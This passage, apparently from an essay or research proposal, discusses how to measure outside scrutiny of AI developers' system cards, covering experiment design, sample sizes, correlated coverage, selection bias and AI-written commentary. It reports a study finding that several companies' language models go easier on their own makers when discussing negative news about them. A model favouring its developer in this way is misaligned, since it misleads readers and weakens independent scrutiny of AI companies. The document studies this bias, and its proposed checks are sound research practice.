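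A randomised version would use a card from a fictional developer with, say, ten claims, some of them false. One group would see only the conclusion of each claim, and the other would also see the thresholds, the number of attempts and the test conditions. The added detail should support some claims and undermine others. Readers who use the detail will become more confident in the claims it supports and less confident in those it undermines, while readers who are just impressed by a longer document will become more confident in all of them.

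The researchers would know which claims were false, so they could count how often readers objected to false claims and how often they objected to true ones. The likelihood ratio is calculated from these two rates, for which the earlier worked example had to use invented figures.

The number of readers depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 40% of people with the short version spot a particular false claim, against 60% with the detailed one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

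(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94

people, or 95 to be safe. A smaller difference, 50% against 60%, would take about 385 per group. Letting each person read some claims in each version, as Bogucka and colleagues did with their two documents, would reduce the numbers, since each reader would serve as their own comparison.

Finding 190 people who can read a system card critically would be hard. Bogucka and colleagues recruited their experts through an online panel for about $12 an hour, and the tasks took under ten minutes. The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent four person-months on it. An affordable experiment would therefore measure how experts read short extracts quickly, which is probably closer to how journalists use these documents than to how METR does.

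### What could distort the results

The most serious problem for any study of real commentary is that many pieces rely on the same evidence. Bratton and colleagues explain that if all the stories from one press release are perfectly correlated, the effective sample size is the number of releases. Real stories fall somewhere between perfect correlation and independence. Suppose researchers collect 100 articles, 20 on each of five cards, and articles on the same card have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure). The 100 articles then carry about as much information as 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or 15, independent ones. Tracing every objection to its origin would help, because the several critics who cited AISLE's experiment on Mythos Preview would then count only once.

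People also choose whether to comment. Security companies with products to sell had a reason to write about Mythos Preview. Someone who finds a card too vague to criticise may write nothing, which would make vague cards look uncontroversial. Researchers could reduce this bias by deciding before a card comes out which commentators to follow, and then recording who stays silent.

Anthropic has both published the longest cards and let METR and others test its models, so if commentary on its cards is more independent, either the detail or the access could be the reason. To control for access, coders can record whether each commentator had used the model and compare only those who had the same access. This is complicated because people who tested Claude Fable 5 sometimes got their answers from Opus 4.8.

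Sumner's successors searched for news up to 28 days after each press release. That window would suit reporting on a model launch, but it would miss Epoch AI's estimate of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, which came out about two months after the card. Early commentators also had no outside tests to cite. Researchers should fix the same periods for every card, perhaps two days, a month and six months, because comparing one card's first week with another's first year would make the second look much better scrutinised.

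The newest difficulty is that some commentary may come from a chatbot rather than the commentator's own reading. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) estimates that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of newly published newspaper articles. Only 4% of the articles it checked for a disclosure of AI use had one. A reporter who asks a chatbot to summarise a system card will pass on a restatement in new words. Overlap counts will miss this repetition, and people coding the claims may mistake it for interpretation.

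The chatbot may also favour the company that made it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Their preregistered experiment found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers than on the other companies. It found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (total favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15. Finke and Casper point out that no usable model could get near 1, so the score understates the bias.

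A model may treat system cards differently from news stories. When a reader asked Claude Opus 4.6 for problems with the charts in Anthropic's own card, it found a real one. Still, Mowshowitz used a Claude model to discuss the Fable 5 card, and a researcher might well use one to code claims about Anthropic, as Zhu did for the first round of work on safety frameworks. Comparing codes from several companies' models would expose this kind of bias, and people should check a sample by hand.

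### The cost of being open

Even a well-designed measurement could do harm if people read it as a ranking of developers. If a sloppy system card draws more hostility than a missing one, the most open developers have a reason to publish less. Outsiders would then know less about the most capable models, which would defeat the purpose of their scrutiny.

As a remedy, supporters of closer scrutiny have proposed that critics put pressure on less open companies at the same time. A critic who uses a developer's own admission against it would also name the rivals that haven't disclosed whether the same thing happened to them, point out that their models could be more dangerous for all anyone knows, and ask them to answer. For example, a critic would explain why the training error that exposed Mythos Preview's private reasoning matters, then ask every other frontier developer whether it had looked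 for the same error.

This remedy is limited because a rival's silence is weak evidence that it has something to hide, and because companies can ignore the question, as xAI did when Fortune asked about a card for Grok 4. Researchers can build the same idea into their results by reporting contradicted claims as a share of all the claims a developer made, and listing the subjects on which it made none. A developer without a system card would then have blanks on every subject where its competitors had scores.
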